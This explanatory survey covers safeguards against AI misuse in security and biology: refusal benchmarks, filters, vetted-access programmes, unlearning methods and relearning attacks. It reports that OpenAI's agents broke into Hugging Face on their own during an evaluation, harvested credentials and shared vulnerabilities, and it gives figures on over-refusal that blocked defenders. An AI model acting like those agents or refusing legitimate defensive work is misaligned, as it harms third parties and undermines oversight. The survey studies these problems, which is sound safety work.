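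Saebo and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a measure called refusal quality, which is the share of safe requests that a model accepts, plus the share of unsafe requests that it refuses, minus 1. This corresponds to s + u − 1, with requests in place of capabilities. Random blocking scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724, slightly below the 0.733 that a rule would score by accepting every analysis and refusing everything else, regardless of what the requests said.

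Refusal training had almost no visible effect on these results. Of the closed models' 5,614 refusals, 99.5% came from the providers' filters or from hand-offs to another model, but the filters may have stopped requests that the models would have refused anyway. The filters sometimes acted too late. Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before a refusal. In 12 cases, Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace before the refusal.

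The benchmark probably overstates what honest users lose, because it counts a hand-off from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 as a refusal even though Opus 5 might have given a good answer. It also provides little evidence about uplift, because the flaws are already known and the three open-weight models hardly ever refused. Those models completed 59% to 64% of the unsafe requests whose results Saebo and colleagues could check, so a criminal whom OpenAI or Anthropic turned away could often have got the same help from one of them. Refusals can prevent more harm when the closed model can do something that no downloadable model can.

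### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how a false alarm can hurt a defender in an emergency. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events.

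Hugging Face wanted AI agents to read the log and reconstruct what had happened. The hosted models' safeguards blocked this because it meant sending them large amounts of real attack code. After switching to GLM-5.2, the company finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left its network.

Hugging Face did not know who was behind the attack when it wrote its account. Saebo and colleagues report that the intruders were OpenAI's own internal agents, which had broken in on their own initiative during a cybersecurity evaluation. The safeguards on public services had hindered Hugging Face but did nothing to stop the agents.

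Hugging Face nevertheless wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident, and it passed its complaint on to the providers. The caveat is sound, because an incident in which a filter blocked a defender does not show how many attackers the same filters have stopped. Anthropic's list for Fable 5 classes log analysis and incident response as benign, so a block like this would be a mistake under those rules. Classifiers can easily make this mistake when most of the text they are checking is attack code.

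### Intent lies outside the text

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that such mistakes happen fundamentally because the harm an answer does depends on how someone uses it, and the model usually lacks that information. Their main example is a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up passwords or opening a malicious file. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketing campaign from a fraud, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

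Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where the attack happens. An email provider can scan links and attachments, and notice when one sender writes to a million strangers. Those defences work whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

Their argument fits most of the cases above, since a penetration tester and a criminal can send identical requests. Adding an explanation doesn't help much, because the criminal can type the same one. Saebo and colleagues added a plausible reason, such as a job on a security team, to requests from 50 of their tasks. Three of the five models they tested changed little. Opus 5.5 helped less often with safe requests, and GPT-5.6 Terra helped more often with unsafe ones.

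But the argument proves less than it may seem to, for two reasons. First, the purpose of some requests is clear. Few honest people need software that extorts money from a hospital, so a classifier can block such requests with little effect on anyone else. Second, a hosted provider sees more than one request. It can check who its customers are, and it can notice when an account asks for the separate pieces of an attack over several days, which is one reason Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days. These methods make safety a property of the whole service, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, but they give the provider a larger role than the email example suggests.

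### A mathematical limit on filters

Other critics accept that some requests are plainly harmful but ask whether a filter can always recognise them. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some language models, it is easy to construct prompts that produce harmful answers but that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless prompts. They also describe a setting in which checking the model's output is computationally intractable.

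The proofs use ideas from cryptography. An eavesdropper without the key can't tell an encrypted threat from an encrypted greeting, and a filter with too little computing power can similarly be unable to tell a harmful prompt from a harmless one, even when the model can interpret both. The result about prompts relies on time-lock puzzles, which nobody can solve without a set amount of computing time. Cryptographers believe such puzzles exist but haven't proved it, just as they haven't proved that the Advanced Encryption Standard is secure.

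The result also assumes that the filter has less computing power than the model, which is realistic because providers want filters that are cheap and fast enough to run on every request. Another assumption is that the filter can't examine the model's internal calculations. The result shows that suitable models exist, but not that every commercial model is one of them or that criminals are using such prompts. The theorem rules out a perfect filter of this kind, but a filter with a gap that only experts can find may still stop most criminals, and the theorem doesn't establish how large c can be for a good filter.

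Developers could get around the theorem by giving the filter as much computing power as the model, which might double the cost of each answer. They could also let the filter read the model's internal activations, as the first stage of Fable 5's check does, since a model has to decode a disguised request before it can answer. Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model are not enough and that judgement has to be part of the model.

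## Restricting the strongest capabilities to vetted users and fixed outputs

A classifier that sees only a request to attack a network can't tell whether the network's owner has given permission. The company that runs the model can ask for evidence of this permission before it relaxes the classifier. It can also keep users away from its strongest model and send them only a particular kind of result, such as a patch. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) set out the principles behind both methods when the main example was GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI feared people would use to mass-produce disinformation.

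### Lending out a tool

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives people both a tool they can use and information they can copy. Hosting the model instead lets people use it without getting the weights, which Shevlane compares to issuing a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

Publishing only part of the information is a poor compromise. Shevlane gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose answers were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. People who found substitute code online could run the full chatbot, including its offensive answers, while everyone else had nothing they could use.

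Structured access combines rules about who may use a model, and for what, with measures to stop users from altering or copying the model to escape those rules. A provider gets most of that protection by keeping the weights on its own computers, and it can then set rules based on who the user is as well as on the text. Shevlane imagines a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients. It could turn away customers who plan to use the model for diagnosis instead of removing medicine from the training data, so a medical student could still ask how kidneys work. The provider can also monitor use, limit the number of requests, close accounts and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

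A provider can do all this because the computation happens on its machines. Unlike the company behind an end-to-end encrypted app, it normally receives what users send in readable form. Users also have different incentives. Exceptional access has to work on suspects who would rather avoid it, whereas a security tester who wants more help from a model has a reason to prove who they are.

### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

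Anthropic gave an initial group of about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. An expansion in June brought the total to roughly 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) names Microsoft, Nvidia and Google among the initial group, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency received access in the expansion.

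Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards it called robust enough. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, a less restricted version.

A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version that combined the two schemes into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and later Mythos models.

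| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

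Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a guide for applicants, lists the admission rules. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A penetration testing firm applying for the Red Team tier needs a credential that Anthropic can check, such as a recent credit for discovering a published flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier together with the US government. Every tier forbids extortion and mass data destruction, and some classifiers stay on.

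Companies with their own testing teams must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic has verified the tester, but it relies on the company's word that each test has been approved.

The guide doesn't say how many applicants were admitted. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, cites Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found by Glasswing partners between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Even an exact count would not show how many of these flaws the partners could not have found with models that anyone can use, which is the defenders' equivalent of uplift.

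### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's counterpart is Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak. In April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's attempt to make such tools widely available with Anthropic's much shorter access list. The two programmes have since become similar. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and accepts individuals, who need a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and individuals can't apply for it. Even Red members need separate approval to use the newest restricted model, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced in November 2026. According to OpenAI, Blue members are still subject to the same safeguards as the public when they use GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest flagship.

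In an internal test reported in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques. It completed 2.0% with Blue access, which switches off the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for Red members that OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

Switching off the filters made almost no difference because the model refused nearly everything they would have blocked. In CyberDualEval, nearly all refusals came from filters, but OpenAI's result suggests that refusal training would have stopped many of those requests anyway. OpenAI's test covers only the most aggressive requests, so it is weak evidence of how useful Blue is for ordinary defensive work. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber gave a user the Mac program they asked for, which gets past the system's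 password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies, the files that keep people logged in to websites. A thief would want the same program, so OpenAI depends on its vetting to keep thieves from getting this kind of help.

### Sending out patches instead of answers

A provider can also let less closely vetted people benefit from a model by sharing only its outputs. Shevlane mentions an early example in which DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions of COVID-19 protein structures without letting them use the model.

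Anthropic adopted a similar approach for Mythos 5 on August 21, making the model available through Claude Security, a scanning tool for customers on its Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user can steer the model directly, and that the risk is "much lower" if users can receive only a patch or an alert.

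Suppose one of those customers makes file-sharing software with a flaw like the one in FreeBSD. An administrator switches on Claude Security, and a programmer selects the repository that holds the program's source code. Mythos 5 reads the code, but the programmer can't prompt it or see its raw output. The tool returns the type of flaw, severity and confidence ratings, and a suggested fix, which here would be to reject messages that are too long. The programmer then prepares the patch in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with whatever models the company already has access to. A person has to review and approve the patch before it goes in.

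Security companies can build Mythos into their own products on similar terms. Since October, Anthropic has also accepted applications for managed services, in which a security firm's staff run the model and the customer receives only work the staff have reviewed. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a comparable arrangement with firms such as Accenture and Cisco, which have access to the models but don't pass it on to their customers.

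### Can an attacker use a finding?

A finding gives the location and type of a flaw, so an attacker who reads it doesn't have to search for one. The attacker still has to write an exploit, but a strong model makes that quick. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos wrote one for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. If Claude Security works as intended, its users can't ask Mythos to write exploits, so an attacker would have to rely on their own skill or a weaker model. That is a real obstacle for now, but it will shrink as freely available models get better at writing exploits.

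The protection therefore depends heavily on whose code the tool scans. A company that learns of a flaw in its own software can fix it. Anthropic says Claude Security scans "code you own", but its announcement describes no check of ownership, and anyone can copy open-source code. A criminal with a business account might submit a copy of a widely used program and receive a list of unpatched flaws. The account's payment records and logs should deter some people. Delivering findings to a program's maintainers would be safer. Anthropic (2026) moved toward this in October with OSS Scanner, which offers open-source projects free, regular scans.

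Fixed outputs also make the tool less useful to honest users. These users get a severity rating but no working exploit like the one that showed how serious the FreeBSD flaw was, and a penetration tester gets little from the tool. But most software companies want their flaws fixed more than they want exploits, so u can be high for them even though they can't use the model freely.

### Who gets left out

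Glasswing favoured organisations whose failure would do the most damage. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it gives a town's water company or a small hospital the lowest priority. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) adds that Mythos is expensive even for approved users and that the gap between "haves and have-nots" in cybersecurity has widened.

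Anthropic has since set up a $35 million fund of credits for open-source security. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced a $1 billion commitment for subsidised access, training and support for essential services. The Defense tier also admits individual researchers, but independent penetration testers still can't join the Red Team tier because only organisations can apply.

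Foreign defenders have had less certain access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations were the first customers to get Mythos 5 back after the June order. A Korean developers' forum post, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), notes that Mythos 5.1 was open only to some vetted US organisations until the October expansion. A hospital in Seoul may run the same vulnerable software as one in Chicago, so delaying access for foreign defenders gives criminals more time to attack them.

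### Monitoring, and the companies' power to choose

Anthropic requires 30-day retention of traffic for Fable 5, and normally for Mythos models too. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the bargain as closer surveillance in return for access without the filters. Forrester points out that the rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had promised to keep nothing. Anthropic has since let eligible members keep existing contracts of this kind for now, and it is developing a system that would run automated safety checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

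Retained traffic could include details of unpatched flaws in power grids and banks, which would make it the kind of concentrated target that Abelson and colleagues feared escrow keys would become. Deleting the traffic after a month limits what an intruder could take. Anthropic says it logs all human access to the data.

The companies also choose who may defend themselves with the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and that selective access lets both companies earn money from models they consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

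Shevlane anticipated the objection and replied that governments could set the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also disputed that publishing weights would share out power, because it would give everyone the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it. His argument is a good one for public rules, but it doesn't justify leaving the choice to the companies. The US government now takes part in reviews for the Specialized tier, but this offers little reassurance to applicants from other countries.

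### Impostors, stolen accounts and stolen weights

Vetting fails if a criminal passes the checks or hijacks a vetted user's account. If 1,000 organisations each filled all 75 Red Team places, and criminals hijacked one account in 10,000 each year, they would get seven or eight accounts a year, each with access to a model that writes exploits on request. A failure of some kind may already have happened. According to a VKTR headline, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch.

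Both companies have tightened their account rules. At least every seven days, members of Anthropic's Defense tier must replace the keys their programs use to log in. From December 15, 2026, they will need a login method that resists phishing and will no longer be allowed to use long-lived keys. These measures raise c, and a provider that notices a hijacked account can close it.

An honest, vetted user can also lose control of the model, as OpenAI did when its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to two OpenAI employees cited in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), the agents set up a message board to share vulnerabilities that helped them get in. Checking a user's identity does not reduce this risk. OpenAI advises Daybreak members to run security work in isolated environments and encourages them to use a mode that reviews an agent's riskier actions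 before the agent takes them.

The worst failure would be theft of the weights. Someone who copied them could run the model privately, with no vetting, logs or account for the provider to close. Structured access therefore depends on the security of the provider's computers. A rival could also copy some of the model's abilities without a break-in, by training another model on its answers (distillation). Providers can limit the number of requests, and Anthropic's classifiers route suspected distillation attempts to a weaker model.

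### Buying time

Anthropic says that restricting access through Glasswing gave defenders "a window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. OpenAI says its own window is narrowing. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, as AISI found for two earlier ones, the window that opened with Mythos Preview in April would close between August and November 2026. After that, withholding the same abilities would do little to hinder malicious users but would still burden honest ones. Providers would then have reason to relax the rules for older abilities and keep vetting users for newer ones.

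How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it. Finding 129,000 vulnerabilities protects no one until someone fixes them and users install the patches. In October, Anthropic conceded that its partners had found many flaws but that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough.

Anthropic also vets life scientists who want its models without the biology safeguards, but a few months' delay is probably less useful in biology than in software security. A programmer can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours of learning about it, but people remain vulnerable to a new virus until someone has developed, tested and manufactured a vaccine.

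## Removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, whereas classifiers and vetting control who can get that knowledge out. If unlearning worked perfectly, a jailbreak could not recover the knowledge, and stolen or published weights would be much less dangerous. Unlearning also takes much less work than leaving the material out of the training data, which requires finding it among trillions of words and training a new model. Unlearning is usually a short round of fine-tuning on an existing model.

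### Forgetting some things while keeping others

The developer needs two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as papers on making viruses more transmissible, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. Training has to change how the model responds to the forget set without changing how it responds to the retain set. These goals conflict because the same weights handle both sets, and they conflict more when the sets cover related subjects.

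The simplest way to make a model forget something is gradient ascent, which runs training backwards so that the next word of each example becomes less likely instead of more likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that this method has no natural stopping point. Each step pushes just as hard against answers the model has already forgotten, and the damage spreads until the model writes gibberish.

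Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, avoided this by giving the training a fixed target. Their method, now known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), works on the model's internal activations. RMU minimises

L = average over the forget set of ‖M(x) − k·r‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖M(x) − M₀(x)‖².

M(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads the text x, and M₀(x) is the same list for the original model. The double bars denote the distance between two lists. In the first term, r is a random direction and k sets how far to push the activations along it. This term is small when all hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations, which give the later layers no usable information. The second term is small when harmless text produces the same activations as before, and α sets the weight of this term.

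A made-up example with only two activations shows the conflict. A hazardous passage produces (2, 1) and the target k·r is (6, 8), so the first term starts at 4² + 7² = 65. One possible change to the weights moves the passage to (5, 5) and cuts that term to 1² + 3² = 10. The same change moves a harmless passage on a related subject from (2, 2) to (4, 3), which adds 2² + 1² = 5 to the second average. If α is 1, the total falls from 65 to 15, so the change is an improvement. If α is 100, the total rises to 510, so the change is rejected and the hazardous knowledge remains. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU is too crude because it pushes all the activations this way, not just the ones that carry the hazardous knowledge.

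Zhang, Lin and colleagues proposed Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), which works on the model's answers instead of its activations. Like gradient ascent, it makes each answer in the forget set less likely, but its push weakens as the answer's probability falls further below its value in the original model. At the simplest setting, an answer that has become a hundred times less likely receives only about 2% of the original push. The group tested NPO on TOFU, a collection of facts about 200 invented authors, after training the model on those facts. With a retain term added, NPO was the first method to make the model forget half of the authors reasonably well, while earlier methods had struggled with a tenth.

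### The WMDP test and its blind spots

Most of this research uses the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published alongside their method, to measure hazardous knowledge. It has 4,157 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four possible answers, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. A public test can't include instructions for a weapon, so the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses. The group also held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public test seems a reasonable guide to whether a model knows the more dangerous facts.

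An early version of RMU, which used a direction from "expert" to "novice" instead of a random one, cut the Zephyr-7B model's score on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set, which was text from Wikipedia, did little to protect those subjects. Li and colleagues had collected more closely related texts to retain, but the method worked better without them because they could teach the model some of what it was supposed to forget.

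A high score on WMDP doesn't show that a model can plan an attack, because answering separate multiple-choice questions is much easier than combining the facts into a working procedure. Some of the questions also test useful knowledge, such as reverse genetics and the viruses used in gene therapy. The group judged that the general public gains little from knowing about these viruses, but gene therapy researchers do benefit from it. When unlearning lowers the WMDP score, some of what looks like removed harm is therefore lost benefit. The group suggested giving approved researchers the original model and everyone else the unlearned one, which would combine unlearning with structured access.

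### Four methods on the same model

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, compared several methods on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Their own method, Token Inoculation, is almost the opposite of unlearning. It teaches the model hazardous answers, but only when a special marker is present.

The model first trains on 5,000 biology documents in which software has put the marker before every sentence that looks hazardous, about 40% of the sentences. It then trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker just before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker. Ordinary questions and conversations make up the rest of the training. When the public uses the model, the marker is absent and the model usually refuses hazardous questions.

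In the table, scores on WMDP's biology questions stand in for harmful capability, and an average of MMLU scores in biology, virology and non-scientific subjects stands in for useful capability.

| Method | Hazardous biology | General questions | s | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.71 | 0.91 |
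| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.77 | 0.93 |

NPO is barely above the line s = 1 − u, so on this model it did little better than blocking requests at random. Refusal training removes nearly all the harm but also loses 40% of the general score. RMU and Token Inoculation separate harm from benefit much better.

RMU's s of 0.71 is misleadingly low. The RMU model scores 22.9%, slightly below guessing, so this test detects no remaining knowledge. Refusal training can score 1.9% because a model that refuses gets no credit for lucky guesses. The difference between 0.71 and 0.77 is therefore poor evidence that Token Inoculation is safer than RMU.

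Token Inoculation's advantage is clearer in virology, the useful subject closest to the hazardous one. It kept 90% of the original model's virology score. RMU kept about two-thirds, judging by the combined safety and utility score that Lee, Han and Yun report for it.

In another test, the models had no answer options and had to write their own answers. The RMU model got 91.2% of the hazardous questions wrong and refused almost none. Wrong answers can still help an attacker if they contain real procedures or quantities, so three AI judges looked for such details. At least one judge found them in 45.0% of the original model's answers, 16.9% of NPO's, 13.8% of RMU's, 6.9% of Token Inoculation's and 3.5% of the refusal-trained model's. On the 142 most hazardous questions, the share rose to 38.7% for RMU and 8.5% for Token Inoculation.

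Multiple-choice questions miss this risk because a wrong letter gives an attacker no useful information. But the judges did not see the correct answers, so they may have flagged procedures that sounded specific but would not work. The test also favoured refusal training and Token Inoculation, because the researchers retrained both for written answers but did not retrain the unlearned models.

### Does a model need to know what it refuses?

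Lee, Han and Yun argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the answers it has to withhold. Plain refusal training makes a model refuse whatever resembles the hazardous questions, and ordinary virology questions resemble them closely. The model refused 97 of 166 virology questions after plain refusal training, but only 33 after Token Inoculation, which trains it on both the answer and the refusal. They argue that whether the model refuses can then depend on the answer it would otherwise give, and that harmless and hazardous questions differ more in their answers than in their wording.

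To test this, the researchers varied the share of correct answers in the marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Models that ended up with more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 training runs (1 would be a perfect match). This moderately supports their idea. They controlled how many answers were correct, but not how much each model ended up knowing, and training on wrong answers may have harmed its judgement in other ways. If the researchers are right, a provider that removes hazardous knowledge also makes its model worse at recognising hazardous questions.

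Token Inoculation is only for hosted models. When the researchers supplied the marker themselves, the model scored 80.4% on the hazardous questions, slightly higher than the original model. A provider can keep the marker from users, and typing it into a question slightly increased refusals. A provider could also, in principle, enable the marker for vetted scientists. But anyone with the weights could insert the marker and recover all the hazardous knowledge, so the researchers exclude that case from their claims.

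### Deleted or hidden?

Unlearning could do better than Token Inoculation once the weights are public, but only if it deletes knowledge rather than hiding it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) points out that people can't tell what RMU removed by reading the altered weights. Researchers therefore have to test the model.

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge had been deleted. They trained simple classifiers to predict the correct answers from the unlearned model's activations, and the classifiers did only slightly better than guessing. They also tried an automated jailbreak on one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The jailbreak worked on the original model, Yi-34B, in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps.

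Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a harder test. It uses facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. The researchers apply unlearning to all of the facts, retrain the model on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. Retraining on some dates would not reveal the others if unlearning had deleted them, but it could bring them back if the model had only learned to stop outputting them.

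Deeb and Roger unlearned facts from Llama 3 8B with RMU and two other methods, then retrained the model on 628 of them. On the held-out facts, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This was true of historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Retraining also restored most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that the WMDP group had published. The weights still contained knowledge that the earlier probes and jailbreaks had not revealed.

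Deeb and Roger got a different result when they taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning. With two of the three methods, retraining recovered less than 35%. TOFU's facts about invented authors are also taught by fine-tuning, so NPO's success on TOFU may not carry over to what a model learns in its original training.

### Attempts at more durable removal

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that a model can behave as if it had never been trained on some material and still retain it. They took a model that had been trained on the material and taught it to copy the outputs of one that had not. Their outputs then matched almost perfectly, but the first model relearned the material much faster than the second.

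One way to make unlearning harder to reverse is to distil the unlearned model into a new network that starts with random weights. The new network learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, so knowledge that never appears in those outputs is mostly left behind. Researchers tested this by removing Korean from a small model trained on Korean and English, and multiplication and division from one trained on arithmetic. In both cases distillation made relearning much slower, and sometimes nearly as slow as in a model trained without the material.

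These results make it more plausible that Kimi K3 could have learned general skills from Fable's filtered answers without learning to write exploits. But English and Korean are easy to separate. Arithmetic was harder. Before distillation, RMU had cut accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%, although the model was supposed to keep those skills.

Distilling into a new network takes about as much computing as training one. Lee, Foote and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights, then repairing them by training on the model's outputs from before the damage. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing. They then tried a milder version on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. Relearning became slower, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower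 on average, and other methods had a similar tradeoff. The researchers attribute this to a very short repair stage, which used 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

Gradient Sealing, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), tries to block relearning directly. Fine-tuning sends a correction signal back through the network. A unit whose input is far below zero is almost switched off and lets very little of that signal through to the weights behind it. The researchers first train a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden material to see which units become more active. They then train the original model to push those units' inputs far below zero whenever it reads such material. The same training suppresses forbidden answers and protects the retain set.

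To test the method, researchers fine-tuned protected versions of Zephyr-7B on hazardous documents that the defence had not used. The table shows WMDP scores after 125 training updates.

| Defence | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 43.8% |
| NPO | 36.4% | 31.1% |
| RMU | 34.8% | 32.5% |
| Gradient Sealing | 34.1% | 30.2% |

Gradient Sealing did best, but only by about a percentage point. RMU also did well, which suggests that the attack was weak, because Deeb and Roger had recovered most of what RMU hid in the same model. They tried several training speeds and kept the most successful, whereas this attack used one speed and stopped after 150 updates. This attack is therefore a poor test of whether Gradient Sealing lasts.

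The method also failed on the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, in a separate TOFU experiment where the attacker tried to teach the model new facts about the invented authors. After five rounds of training, a score for how readily the model reproduced those facts reached 92.9, compared with 90.9 without any defence. Gradient Sealing cut the score to 45.1 when the defender had used exactly the same facts as the attacker, but a real developer can't count on having those facts.

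Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review this research in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked the same kinds of defences, the best resisted only several hundred steps. So c is still low for anyone who can fine-tune the weights, even though s and u keep improving. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, reports a method that beats RMU on the biology and cybersecurity questions while keeping slightly more general knowledge. Better scores straight after unlearning don't show that the knowledge is harder to restore.

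### Cyber skills

The evidence is thinner for cybersecurity than for biology. The early version of RMU cut scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9% for Zephyr-7B and from 45.8% to 29.2% for Yi-34B. These results are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the original models scored only about 18 and 21 percentage points above that level, so there was not much knowledge to remove.

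The questions cover hacking tools, the stages of an attack and how to interpret code, with a few very simple exploit tasks. To write its FreeBSD exploit, Mythos Preview had to reason about the program it was examining, and a model could still do that after forgetting what a particular hacking tool does. None of these studies had a model write a serious exploit or repair a real flaw before and after unlearning, so they give no estimate of s or u for the skills that worried Anthropic most.

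Harmful and useful security knowledge overlap closely. When Lee, Han and Yun adapted Token Inoculation to cybersecurity, they had to add more than 4,000 security documents and nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to stop the model from refusing too much. For biology, general text and questions had been enough. Their software also identified hazardous-looking sentences partly by the names of standard C functions for printing text and reserving memory, which someone patching the FreeBSD flaw might well use too. The adapted method still offered a better compromise than the alternatives they tried, but they measured this with multiple-choice questions.

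It is also unclear whether unlearning can delete a cyber skill. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that are independent of each other, so that retraining a model on some can't teach it the others. They say the test doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because training on one set of programming problems makes a model better at the rest.

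## Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Unlearning often hides knowledge in a model without deleting it. If a filter on the training data works, the weights never contain that knowledge. But the developer has to choose what to leave out before the most expensive stage of training, and may not discover a bad choice until that stage is over. The filter also has to avoid removing too much useful science.

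### How a filter chooses documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many.

Their filter had two steps. The researchers first used a language model to pick 6,178 technical terms, such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly", out of the hazardous biology papers that the WMDP group had collected for unlearning. A simple program searched every document for these terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data. To decide which of the rest to keep, the researchers used a classifier trained on examples of hazardous papers and harmless text. Because the word search needs so little computing power, the whole process added less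 than 1% to the computing needed for training.

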